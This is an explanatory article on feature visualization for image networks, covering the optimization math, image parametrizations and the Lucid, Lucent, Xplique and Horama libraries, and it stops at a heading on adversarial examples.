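# Feature visualization libraries for image networks and the design of image parametrizations

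## What feature visualization is

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is a method for finding out what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. An optimization algorithm starts from random noise and changes the image little by little until the chosen part responds strongly, so the researcher doesn't have to search through photographs for ones that excite it. The resulting image may show stripes, fur or a dog's snout, which the researcher takes as a clue to what that part has learned to detect. Free software libraries such as Lucid, Lucent and Xplique provide the optimization loop and a choice of ways to represent the image during optimization.

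### From pixels to activations

An image network receives a picture as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel that give the strength of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels on a side is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this list through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Each new number is called an activation, and the function that computes it is called a neuron. A neuron typically takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a fixed nonlinear step. In GoogLeNet, the network that the best-known articles on feature visualization use, this step replaces every negative sum with zero. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, counts 22 layers with adjustable weights. Training adjusts those weights over many labelled photographs until the network's outputs match the labels.

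GoogLeNet is a convolutional network. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small window of the layer below, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter for vertical edges produces a map of activations that are high wherever a vertical edge occurs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, describes a layer's activations as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and one for the filter. A neuron is one cell of this cube, and a channel is a slice containing all the neurons that apply one filter at different positions. The network's final layers compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as "banana" or "dumbbell". The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers can visualize any of these, or a direction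 in a layer, which is a weighted combination of its neurons. The word "unit" covers them all.

### Climbing the gradient

These operations all have derivatives (except that the step that replaces negatives with zero lacks one at zero itself), so by the chain rule their composition has one too. For any activation, there is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose a little. This list is the gradient with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes it in one pass from the chosen unit back to the pixels. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that training uses backpropagation to correct the weights, while feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

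As a formula, the problem is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x L(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $L$ is the objective (usually the activation of the chosen unit) and $x^*$ is the image that makes it greatest. No closed expression gives $x^*$ for a deep network, so the optimizer climbs towards it by gradient ascent:

1. Fill an image $x_0$ with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read off $L(x_t)$.
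3. Backpropagate from the unit to the pixels to obtain the gradient $\partial L / \partial x_t$.
4. Move the image a small step $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon \, \partial L / \partial x_t$, and go back to step 2 until $L$ stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

The climb ends on a local maximum. A higher one may exist elsewhere.

For a neuron in the first layer, the best image can be worked out by hand. The neuron first computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$. If $w \cdot x$ is positive, raising the image's contrast increases the sum without limit, so the size of $x$ must be constrained. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, impose $\lVert x \rVert = \rho$. The best image is then $x^* = \rho \, w / \lVert w \rVert$, which is a picture of the filter itself, such as an edge for an edge filter.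 This solution doesn't carry over to deeper layers because of the nonlinear steps between the image and the neuron.

The name "activation maximization" comes from Erhan and colleagues, who worked with small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They started the optimization from nine random images per unit and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They started from a blank image and subtracted a penalty on the image's squared norm, $\lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$, from the class score. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, turned noise into images of bananas.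 They also amplified whatever a whole layer detected in an existing photograph, so that birds appeared in clouds. Google published the code as DeepDream, and according to Google's blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a small art movement grew up around it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in the Distill article *Feature Visualization*, applied the same techniques to individual neurons and channels. They categorized the many tricks researchers had accumulated, and released images for every channel of GoogLeNet together with their code, the library Lucid.

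### What to maximize

For a class, a researcher can maximize either the logit $S_c$ or the probability

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

and the choice shows in the picture. An optimizer can raise $p_c$ by raising $S_c$, but it can also push down the scores of the other classes, which need not put anything of class $c$ into the image. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit for this reason, and their attempts with the probability gave less distinct pictures. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits. They mention a rival explanation, that the softmax is simply hard to optimize through, but a standard remedy for that difficulty did not help them, which counts somewhat against it.

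Optimizing a logit can produce an image that isn't specific to its class. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit as well, since the two antelopes look alike. A researcher who wants to know what distinguishes the hartebeest unit therefore has a reason to optimize the probability instead, provided that some other constraint keeps the image natural.

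Inside the network, the optimization target is usually a single neuron or a channel. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Distill, 2018) explains that every part of the image is then near the centre of some neuron's window, so the optimizer fills the frame with copies of the preferred pattern. The repetition in many published images therefore comes from the objective and is not evidence that the unit responds to repetition.

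### Why make an image when one could find one

The alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers call these dataset examples. The method is easy and the photographs are real, but it is hard to interpret what they show about the unit. Erhan and colleagues asked how many to keep and how to tell which part of each one mattered. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The collection may also lack the most informative image.

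*Feature Visualization* bases its case for optimization on this ambiguity. A search through photographs returns the cause of an activation along with whatever usually accompanies it, whereas an optimizer that starts from noise adds only what raises the activation. One example is unit 6 of the GoogLeNet layer mixed4a, captioned "Baseball—or stripes?" Koop (2021) reproduces the figure in a set of lecture slides, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who had only the photographs might conclude that the unit detects baseballs. The optimized image points to stripes, and a natural reading is that the unit responds to the stitching on the ball, and that the ball appears in the photographs because that is where such stitching is found.

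When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the optimization worked correctly, because the arm raised the class score and was therefore part of what the network responded to. Optimization separates the causes of a particular network's response from features that merely occur alongside them, but the network may have learned to respond to an accidental feature of its training photographs. Optimized images can reveal this, which is useful because it is harder to discover from photographs in which every dumbbell has an arm anyway.

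Optimization is also more flexible. A researcher can use it to find how an image would have to change for a second neuron to respond too, or to follow one unit's image during training. But Olah and colleagues concede that dataset examples have an advantage, because they show variety and include weak and middling responses as well as extreme ones. A single optimized image can mislead. The one for unit 143 of mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. When the researchers added a term to the objective that forced several images to differ, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better explanation. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

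So each kind of evidence can be used to check the other. The argument for optimization also depends on the optimizer producing legible images, but without constraints it tends to produce high-frequency noise. Later experiments tested whether people learn more from the optimized images than from photographs.

### Waves: frequency, magnitude and phase

"High-frequency" refers to spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats over a given distance. A sky that brightens gradually towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, while the weave of a cloth has a high one. A pattern that alternates from each pixel to the next has the highest frequency that a grid of pixels can hold.

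The Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency and direction. For a grey image $N$ pixels on a side, the brightness at column $a$ and row $b$ is

$$x(a,b) = \sum_{u,v} r_{u,v} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (ua + vb)}{N} + \varphi_{u,v}\right)$$

where $u$ and $v$ count how many times a wave repeats across and down the image. The number $r_{u,v}$ is the wave's magnitude, or strength. The angle $\varphi_{u,v}$ is its phase, which fixes where the crests lie: a change of phase slides the stripes sideways and leaves them as strong as before. A colour image needs one such sum for each of red, green and blue. Nothing gets lost in the translation, and a computer can go back and forth between pixels and waves exactly.

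Magnitudes determine how much coarse and fine structure an image has, and phases determine where that structure appears. A sharp edge, for example, appears only where the crests and troughs of many waves line up. To keep the result close to natural images, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) holds the magnitudes constant and optimizes only the phases.

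### Convolutions and patches

The patterns a neuron can respond to also depend on the kind of network. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In a convolutional network, this region widens from layer to layer. It stays centred on the neuron's own position, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes. Neurons in early layers can therefore respond only to small local patterns, and neurons in later layers can respond to progressively larger ones.

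A vision transformer, or ViT, processes an image as patches, without such windows. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, for instance of 16 × 16 pixels, and feed them to a network designed for text as if they were words. A picture 224 pixels on a side gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. An extra vector, attached to no patch, gathers information for the final classification. Two kinds of layer then alternate. In a self-attention layer, every patch's vector draws on the vectors of all the other patches, in proportions that the network computes from their content. The other kind processes each vector separately. A unit in a ViT is typically one entry of these vectors, and from the first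 attention layer onwards its value can depend on any pixel in the image.

The design also lacks most of the assumptions about images that are built into a convolutional network. At the start of training, the position vectors don't encode which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of an image from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs without strong regularization scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. ViTs trained on 14 to 300 million images matched or outperformed convolutional networks.

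### One objective, many images

The same network, unit and objective can produce different pictures, depending on what the optimizer adjusts. It can adjust the pixels directly, or it can adjust other numbers $z$ that a differentiable function $g$ turns into an image, $x = g(z)$, and maximize $L(g(z))$. The function $g$ is the image parametrization. For example, $z$ may describe the waves that add up to the image.

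Optimizing waves instead of pixels changes the visualization, even though waves can express every image that pixels can and the unit responds to a given image in the same way however the software stores it. When Olah and colleagues moved from pixels to rescaled waves and rearranged colour axes, they got "quite different visualizations", which also looked much better to them and took shape faster. They add that a fair comparison is hard because the result also depends on settings such as step size. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* treats the effect as general and attributes part of it to the objective's many local maxima. If $g$ gives broad waves more weight than fine ones, equal steps in $z$ change the broad waves more, so the optimizer moves away from the same initial noise in a different direction and can reach a different local maximum.

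## Lucid, Lucent, Xplique and other libraries: how the software is built

Lucid began as code by Mordvintsev, part of which he had already published. According to the credits of *Feature Visualization*, he, Olah and Schubert refined it into a library. Google announced its release in 2018. In the Lucid tutorial, its developers call the library "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". The main difference from DeepDream is that a researcher can change one ingredient of a visualization without changing the others.

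The code is split into modules. `objectives` defines the quantity the optimizer maximizes, `param` contains the image parametrizations, and `transform` contains the random shifts, rotations and rescalings. `render` combines these in the optimization loop, and `modelzoo` provides trained networks.

### One call from start to finish

After the imports, three lines of code in the tutorial produce a visualization:

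```python
model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()
render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

Lucid runs on TensorFlow, and Lucent is its port to PyTorch. TensorFlow and PyTorch are the two main neural network frameworks, which are programs that compute with large arrays and derive gradients automatically. Lucent's shortest example ends with `render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a:476")`, where `model` is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

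Both calls target channel 476 of mixed4a, the third of GoogLeNet's nine inception modules (blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side). Judging by their names, they read the channel at slightly different points. The suffix `pre_relu` selects the weighted sums before the network replaces negatives with zero. Where a sum is negative, both the value after that step and its gradient are zero. If the initial noise doesn't activate the channel, the optimizer then has no gradient to follow unless the software substitutes one.

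`load_graphdef` reads the network's structure and trained weights from a file. In TensorFlow 1, a program first describes the whole computation as a graph, then runs the graph as many times as needed. The user picks a layer by its name in the graph. The tutorial lists 16 layer names for GoogLeNet, from `conv2d0` near the input to `mixed5b` near the output.

**Building the objective.** The text "mixed4a:476" is shorthand. According to the reference documentation of Lucent, the library converts any string of the form "layer:n" into the objective `channel(layer, n)`. As Lucent's *Native Objectives* explains, this objective is the mean activation over all positions in the channel. For a channel that covers $H \times W$ positions, the optimizer therefore tries to raise

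$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} a_{h,w,476}$$

where $a_{h,w,476}$ is the activation at row $h$ and column $w$.

The renderer calls `param_f`, a function that sets up the numbers $z$ and the rule $g$ for turning them into an image. For example, the tutorial uses `param.image(128, fft=True, decorrelate=True)` to make an image 128 pixels on a side. `fft=True` selects the Fourier parametrization, and `decorrelate=True` selects decorrelated colour. With both set to `False`, the optimizer works on ordinary pixels.

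At every step, the renderer applies new random transformations to the image, such as small shifts and rotations. It must also rescale the colours to the range the network was trained on. The parametrization produces values from 0 to 1, while this copy of GoogLeNet takes values from −117 to 138, so Lucent converts them with $x' = 255x - 117$. Lucent's documentation credits the developer ProGamerGov for this detail.

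**Running the network and backpropagating.** The network processes $x'$ as it would process a photograph, and the software reads off $L$. It then works back through every stage by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = J_g^{\top}\, J_{\tau}^{\top}\, J_s^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}$$

Each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of one stage: the parametrization $g$, the transformations $\tau$ of the current step, or the colour scaling $s$. The scaling multiplies the gradient by 255. Every stage must be differentiable for the gradient to reach $z$. Differentiability is the main condition that a new parametrization has to meet, and many designs meet it.

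**Updating with Adam.** Plain gradient ascent would move each number in $z$ in proportion to its gradient $g_t$. Adam, the optimizer that Olah and colleagues used, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

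The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, the fraction is almost exactly +1 or −1 for every number in $z$, so each one moves by the learning rate $\eta$, whether its gradient is large or small. Adam thus makes the result depend even more on the parametrization, because changing every pixel value by the same amount produces a very different image from changing every wave's coefficients by the same amount.

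The loop repeats 512 times by default. In the tutorial's saved output, Lucid then prints "512 1150.7921", the step number and the value of the objective. That value is a poor guide to image quality, since the same channel reached 2420 with the transformations switched off. To watch the image develop, a user can pass a list of step numbers as `thresholds`, and the renderer keeps a copy of the image at each one.

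### How independent the parts are

This division makes controlled comparisons easy, because a researcher can keep the network, the channel and the transformations fixed, replace `param_f`, and attribute any difference in the images to the parametrization. It also let the developers add very different kinds of image without rewriting the loop. A fork of Lucid (a copy modified by another developer) describes the library's notebooks, which include ones for semi-transparent images, textures on 3D models, and a small network that computes a colour from each pixel's coordinates.

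The modelzoo lets users switch between networks, much as `param` lets them switch between image parametrizations. As of version 0.3, it offers 27 vision models through the same commands, and the README explains how users can import their own. The developers provide the collection so that anyone who studies visualization techniques can try them on more than one model. A technique that works on GoogLeNet may depend on properties specific to that network.

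The parts are independent in the code, but their effects can depend on each other. A learning rate that suits a Fourier parametrization may be far too high or too low for a pixel parametrization, so comparing the two at a single learning rate can mislead.

### Neurons, channels, layers and classes

Most objectives select a different slice of the same activations. In the table, $a_{x,y,z}$ is the activation of channel $z$ at position $(x, y)$, $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $p_c$ is its probability.

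| Objective | What it selects | Quantity to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one channel at one position | $a_{x,y,z}$ |
| Channel | one channel at all positions | mean of $a_{x,y,z}$ over $x$ and $y$ |
| Layer (DeepDream) | all channels at all positions | sum or mean of $a_{x,y,z}^2$ |
| Class logit | one output before the softmax | $S_c$ |
| Class probability | one output after the softmax | $p_c$ |

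For a neuron objective, the user can specify a position. Otherwise, Lucent uses the neuron at the centre of the feature map. If the height and width are even, no neuron lies exactly at the centre, so Lucent uses the bottom-right one of the middle four. The resulting image shows a single copy of the pattern.

The DeepDream objective squares each activation $a$, and the derivative of $a^2$ is $2a$, so the optimizer pushes hardest on the activations that are already strongest. Xplique is a Python toolkit for explaining neural networks that includes feature visualization. According to its documentation page *Feature Visualization*, its default objective for a layer is the mean of the absolute values. This gives strong and weak activations an equal push, so the picture should depend less on which features were strongest at the start.

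To choose between logit and probability, a user just picks the layer before or after the softmax. Xplique's developers recommend removing the softmax from the network altogether. The remedy for the softmax that did not help Olah and colleagues was to optimize the logarithm of the probability:

$$\log p_c = S_c - \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

It probably made no clear difference because the gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$. At any image, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, and Adam cancels most differences in length.

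### Directions

At each position in a layer, the activations form a vector $a$ with one number per channel. A direction objective rewards images for which $a$ points along a chosen vector $v$. Optimizing for a single channel is the special case in which $v$ has a one in that channel's place and zeros elsewhere.

Researchers want to visualize directions that combine neurons because single neurons may not be the natural units of a network. In one example in *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gives a black and white mosaic. The article also reports that Szegedy and colleagues found random directions as meaningful as single neurons, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single neurons interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues mostly agree with the second result, since random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but at a lower rate than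 single neurons. They picked their published examples by hand, so those examples don't settle the question.

Software can measure agreement with a direction in several ways. The dot product $a \cdot v$ grows when the activations point along $v$ and also when they simply get stronger. The cosine similarity, $a \cdot v / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, ignores strength and measures only the angle. Xplique's direction objective combines them:

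$$L = (a \cdot v)\left(\frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert v \rVert}\right)^{p}$$

with $p = 2$ as the default.

Suppose a layer has two channels and $v = (1, 0)$. One image produces the activations $(10, 10)$ and another produces $(5, 0)$. The dot product is higher for the first image (10 versus 5), even though that image activates both channels equally. The cosine is higher for the second image (1 versus 0.71). Xplique's formula gives 5 for both. All three are reasonable definitions of "the image for this direction", but they rank the images differently, and a user can't tell from the function's name which definition applies.

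### Adding and subtracting objectives

All three libraries allow arithmetic on objectives. Lucid's tutorial uses `channel(476) + channel(465)` to optimize one image for both channels. Optimized separately, channel 476 reached 1150.8 and channel 465 reached 1785.3, a total of 2936.1. The joint image reached 2312.0, or 79 per cent of that total. These are single runs with random transformations, so the exact percentage means little, but some loss is normal when one image is optimized for two channels.

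Users can give a unit a negative weight to optimize for an image that the unit does not respond to. An example in Xplique's documentation combines a logit, a layer with weight 3 and a channel with weight −5. It stores the combination as `obj` but mistakenly passes only `logits_obj` to the optimizer. A user who copies the example will get a picture for the logit alone, without any error message.

Other objectives apply to several images at once. Lucent's `channel_interpolate` makes a row of images that shifts gradually from one channel to another. Its `alignment` objective penalizes differences between neighbours in the row, so that a feature such as an eye stays in the same place from one image to the next. According to the documentation, `alignment` may be obsolete, since letting the images share part of their parametrization works quite well by itself.

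### The diversity term

The diversity term is the addition to the objective that pointed to fur texture in unit 143. The software optimizes several images together, and the term penalizes them for being alike. Earlier researchers had used photographs to look for a unit's other patterns. Wei and colleagues recorded activations over the whole training set, grouped them, and optimized an image for the centre of each group. Nguyen and colleagues started the optimization from different photographs, which Olah and colleagues judged to have had limited success. Mordvintsev introduced the diversity method, which needs no photographs, and Olah refined it.

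The difficulty is to define "alike". Comparing pixels would not work, because the same dog's ear drawn in two places would count as two different pictures. The method therefore borrows a measure from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. For each image, the software computes a table called the Gram matrix, with one row and one column per channel:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,i}\; a_{x,y,j}$$

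The entry $G_{i,j}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same positions. Because the formula sums over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together but not where.

The diversity term then compares the matrices of every pair of images $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot \operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \operatorname{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

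where $\operatorname{vec}$ writes a matrix out as one long list. The optimizer raises this term together with the ordinary objective.

A layer with two channels and two positions illustrates how this works. In image A, both channels have activation 1 at the left position and 0 at the right, so all four entries of its Gram matrix are 1. Image B is A with left and right swapped. It has the same Gram matrix, so its similarity to A is 1, the maximum. In image C, the first channel is active on the left and the second on the right. Its Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its similarity to A is $2/(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.71$. The optimizer can therefore lower the similarity by separating two features that used to appear together, but not by moving a pattern.

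In its notebook on diversity, Lucid makes four images for channel 9 of mixed5a with the objective `channel("mixed5a_pre_relu", 9) - 1e2*diversity("mixed5a")`. The user has to subtract the `diversity` term because it evidently measures similarity, whereas the published formula already contains the minus sign. The weight of 100 controls the tradeoff between activation and variety. For this channel, the images in *Feature Visualization* show several types of ball.

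Olah and colleagues describe drawbacks of the method. Pushing the images to differ can add features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, or divide a category unnaturally. The term does not favor a clean separation, such as a football in one image and a tennis ball in another, which Wei's groups of real photographs can provide more naturally. Varied images can also reveal that a unit has no single meaning. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, produced cats and foxes, but also cars. Olah and colleagues took such units as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right parts of a network to study.

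### The successors

Most of the later libraries exist because TensorFlow changed or because researchers moved to PyTorch. Lucid's code depends on building a graph before running any operations, but TensorFlow 2 normally runs each operation immediately, so Luna's developers started their own package. Lucent's developers adapted Lucid for PyTorch. Thomas Fel started Xplique as a side project while he was a graduate student in Toulouse. It covers feature visualization and many other explanation methods. Fel is also the first author of the paper on magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO), the phase-only method, and the code for that paper became Horama, a small PyTorch library. OmniXAI, a general explanation toolkit from the software company Salesforce, has a feature visualizer for both frameworks, as shown in Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)* and *Feature visualization (Tensorflow)*.

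| Library | Framework | Image parametrizations | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | TensorFlow 1 | pixels, Fourier, shared images, coordinate networks, transparency, 3D textures | 27 supplied, others by import |
| Lucent | PyTorch | pixels, Fourier, shared low-resolution images, coordinate networks, generators | GoogLeNet supplied, other PyTorch models |
| Xplique | TensorFlow 2, preferably 2.15 or earlier | Fourier, MACO | TensorFlow models |
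| Salesforce's OmniXAI | PyTorch and TensorFlow | Fourier as an option | PyTorch and TensorFlow image models |
| Horama | PyTorch | Fourier, MACO, a version that starts from a photograph | PyTorch models |

Lucid still has the widest choice of parametrizations, and Lucent comes closest. Lucent's *Index* lists separate modules for colour, coordinate networks, generators and low-resolution images. Xplique and Horama offer fewer parametrizations but include MACO, which appeared six years after *Feature Visualization*.

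In Horama, the user writes the objective as a function that takes a batch of images and returns a number, such as the mean of one class's logits, and passes it to `maco`, `fourier` or `accentuation`. This keeps the library short and the objective explicit. Horama has no catalogue of objectives, so the user has to write anything like a diversity term from scratch.

### Upkeep

The state of these projects in 2026 varies a great deal. Lucid's developers describe it in the README as research code, maintained by volunteers who can't offer much technical support, and state that it does not support TensorFlow 2. Its tutorial stops if the TensorFlow version number does not begin with 1. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *lucid*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, listed the latest release as more than four years old and 398 downloads in a month, so some people still use it.

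The developers meant the notebooks to run without setup in Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser. A command at the top of each notebook switched Colab to TensorFlow 1. Colab later dropped the command, so the original notebooks no longer run there as written, and another developer made the fork of Lucid for TensorFlow 2. The originals need a machine with an old version of TensorFlow, which the user has to install separately because Lucid's installer does not do so by default.

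Lucent has a similar problem. The *torch-lucent* page on piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists nine releases, from 0.1.0 on 21 May 2020 to 0.1.8 on 1 May 2021. The developer of one fork wrote that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer works in Colab with the standard versions of PyTorch and Kornia, a library of image operations for PyTorch. A likely cause is that Lucent requires exactly version 0.4.0 of Kornia but accepts any PyTorch from 1.5.0 upwards, according to a copy of its installation file. The old Kornia therefore has to work with versions of PyTorch released after it.

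Calling the original Lucent repository abandoned may be a little too strong, since Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to it on 21 March 2025 and its owner had not archived it. But the usual command, `pip install torch-lucent`, installs the packaged release, so people who use that command don't get changes made to the repository. The "First steps" introduction in Lucent's documentation instead gives instructions for installing the code from a fork by the developer TomFrederik.

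Xplique is better maintained. piwheels' *Xplique* lists three releases in February 2026 after a gap of sixteen months, the latest being 1.5.2 on the 24th. But it has a similar limitation. TensorFlow 2.16 introduced a new version of Keras, the part of TensorFlow in which most users define their networks, and Xplique's developers warn that some methods may not work with it. They recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier while they work on a fix. Xplique can also wrap PyTorch models, but its table of features lists every feature visualization method as available only for TensorFlow.

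Fukuhara wrote an unofficial PyTorch implementation of MACO, *MACO (MAgnitude Constrained Optimization)*, but now recommends Horama instead. Horama 0.3.0 requires Python 3.7 to 3.10, so it too needs an older environment. Its developers officially reproduce only MACO. They recommend Lucent for code faithful to the original Distill work and Xplique as a maintained TensorFlow implementation. Their advice about Lucent is sound for the method, but anyone who installs the packaged release is likely to run into the Kornia problem.

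Captum, a widely used interpretability library for PyTorch, could have become the standard library for feature visualization code. Developers wrote an "optim" module for it, and the module's README describes it as a continuation of the Lucid team's research. An earlier version of the README called the module unfinished and said it would include code from Lucid's authors. As of July 2026, the example in Captum's main README imports only attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. ProGamerGov published extra lessons for the module in *captum-tutorials* but has not updated them for years. For now, the module is better suited to people who want to read or adapt the code than to people who need a supported tool.

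Salesforce's documentation for OmniXAI also seems dated. The saved output of its PyTorch example includes a warning that PyTorch will remove `torch.irfft`, the function that converts frequencies back into pixels. PyTorch removed it in 2021, so it is worth testing the Fourier option first when installing OmniXAI today.

### What changes without an error message

A library that fails to install at least announces the problem. Other differences between ports leave the program running and change the picture.

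The clearest case is the `direction_neuron` objective, which visualizes a direction at a single position. The developer of one fork of Lucent changed it to use the dot product because, according to the README, this is closer to the original Lucid. If so, the function of the same name in Lucent had been computing something else. As the example with two channels showed, a change of formula can reverse which of two images scores higher. A researcher who moved a study of directions from Lucid to Lucent would have seen different images and could easily have attributed the difference to the network. The same fork also adds an objective for single branches of an inception module and one based on the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares.

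Ports can also omit features of the original. In *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid*, a post on the forum of the fast.ai teaching project, a developer presents a short PyTorch version and says he implemented only one of Lucid's techniques for image quality, jitter (the random shift). His objective is the usual one, the mean activation of a channel. Because the other techniques are missing, his pictures could differ a good deal from Lucid's even for the same network, channel and objective.

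Default settings also differ between libraries. Lucent runs 512 steps. Horama runs 1,000 at a learning rate of 1.0, taking six crops per step from an image 1,000 pixels on a side. Olah and colleagues made the published images in *Feature Visualization* with 2,560 steps, a learning rate of 0.05, decorrelated colour, the Fourier parametrization and a fixed sequence of transformations. Lucid's own quick example runs only a fifth as many steps. This probably matters, because the article reports that images continue to improve as the number of steps grows exponentially.

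Colour scaling is also worth checking. If the user doesn't supply a scaling function, Lucent applies the standard one for torchvision (PyTorch's collection of image models), except for GoogLeNet, as described above. Torchvision's scaling produces values between about −2 and 3. A network trained on a different range would still return activations and gradients, but for an image with the wrong contrast.

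A channel number identifies a channel only within one set of trained weights. If someone retrains GoogLeNet from a different random start, channel 476 of mixed4a will usually detect something else. To reproduce a published picture, a researcher needs the same weights as well as the same architecture.

These differences make exact reproduction harder, even though the libraries share function names. The safest way to reproduce the images in *Feature Visualization* is to use Lucid itself with TensorFlow 1, the original weights and the article's settings. The TensorFlow 2 fork or a repaired fork of Lucent is more convenient, but a researcher should first use it to redraw a few of the published channels and compare the results. Even with a perfect setup, the images won't match pixel for pixel without the same random numbers, because the initial noise and the transformations change from run to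 run. Researchers should therefore check whether the same pattern appears. Those who publish new images can help others make this check by stating the library version, the weights, the layer name with or without `pre_relu`, the formula of the objective, the parametrization, the transformations and the number of steps.

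## Why optimizing raw pixels gives noise, and the penalties used against it

If the optimizer adjusts the pixels directly, with no other constraint on the image, the unit soon responds strongly, but the image is mostly fine-grained noise. *Feature Visualization* compares this image to an optical illusion for networks. Carefully tuning the learning rate doesn't remove the noise. After many steps, some of what the unit genuinely detects tends to appear, but the noise still dominates.

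Class outputs behave the same way. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little random noise, and optimized it until the classifier gave one class a probability of 99.99 per cent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable, because nothing in the objective favours images that look like photographs.

That explains why the images are unnatural, but not why they are noisy. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they did not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form. They suspected that strided convolutions and pooling were an important part of the cause, and thought the patterns were closely related to adversarial examples.

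### Checkerboards in the gradient

A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time along a row. Its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so away from the ends, every odd pixel lies in two windows and every even pixel in one. During backpropagation, a pixel receives a contribution from each window that contains it. If all the weights and incoming gradients equal 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions, the counts multiply:

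$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\\4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Some pixels change four times as fast as others, for reasons unrelated to what the unit detects, so gradient ascent produces a fine grid in the image. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace the grid to uneven overlap between the windows of a strided convolution. Several such layers in a row can compound the unevenness and produce grids at several scales.

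Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, adds a less regular pattern. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value, and the other positions get none. Odena and colleagues believe this causes the disorganized part of the noise.

Evidence that strides can put grids into images comes from generative adversarial networks. In these, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The first network learns from the discriminator's gradients. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images showed a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution in that layer, the pattern was very mild. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the noise in a feature visualization comes from strides.

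### Adversarial examples

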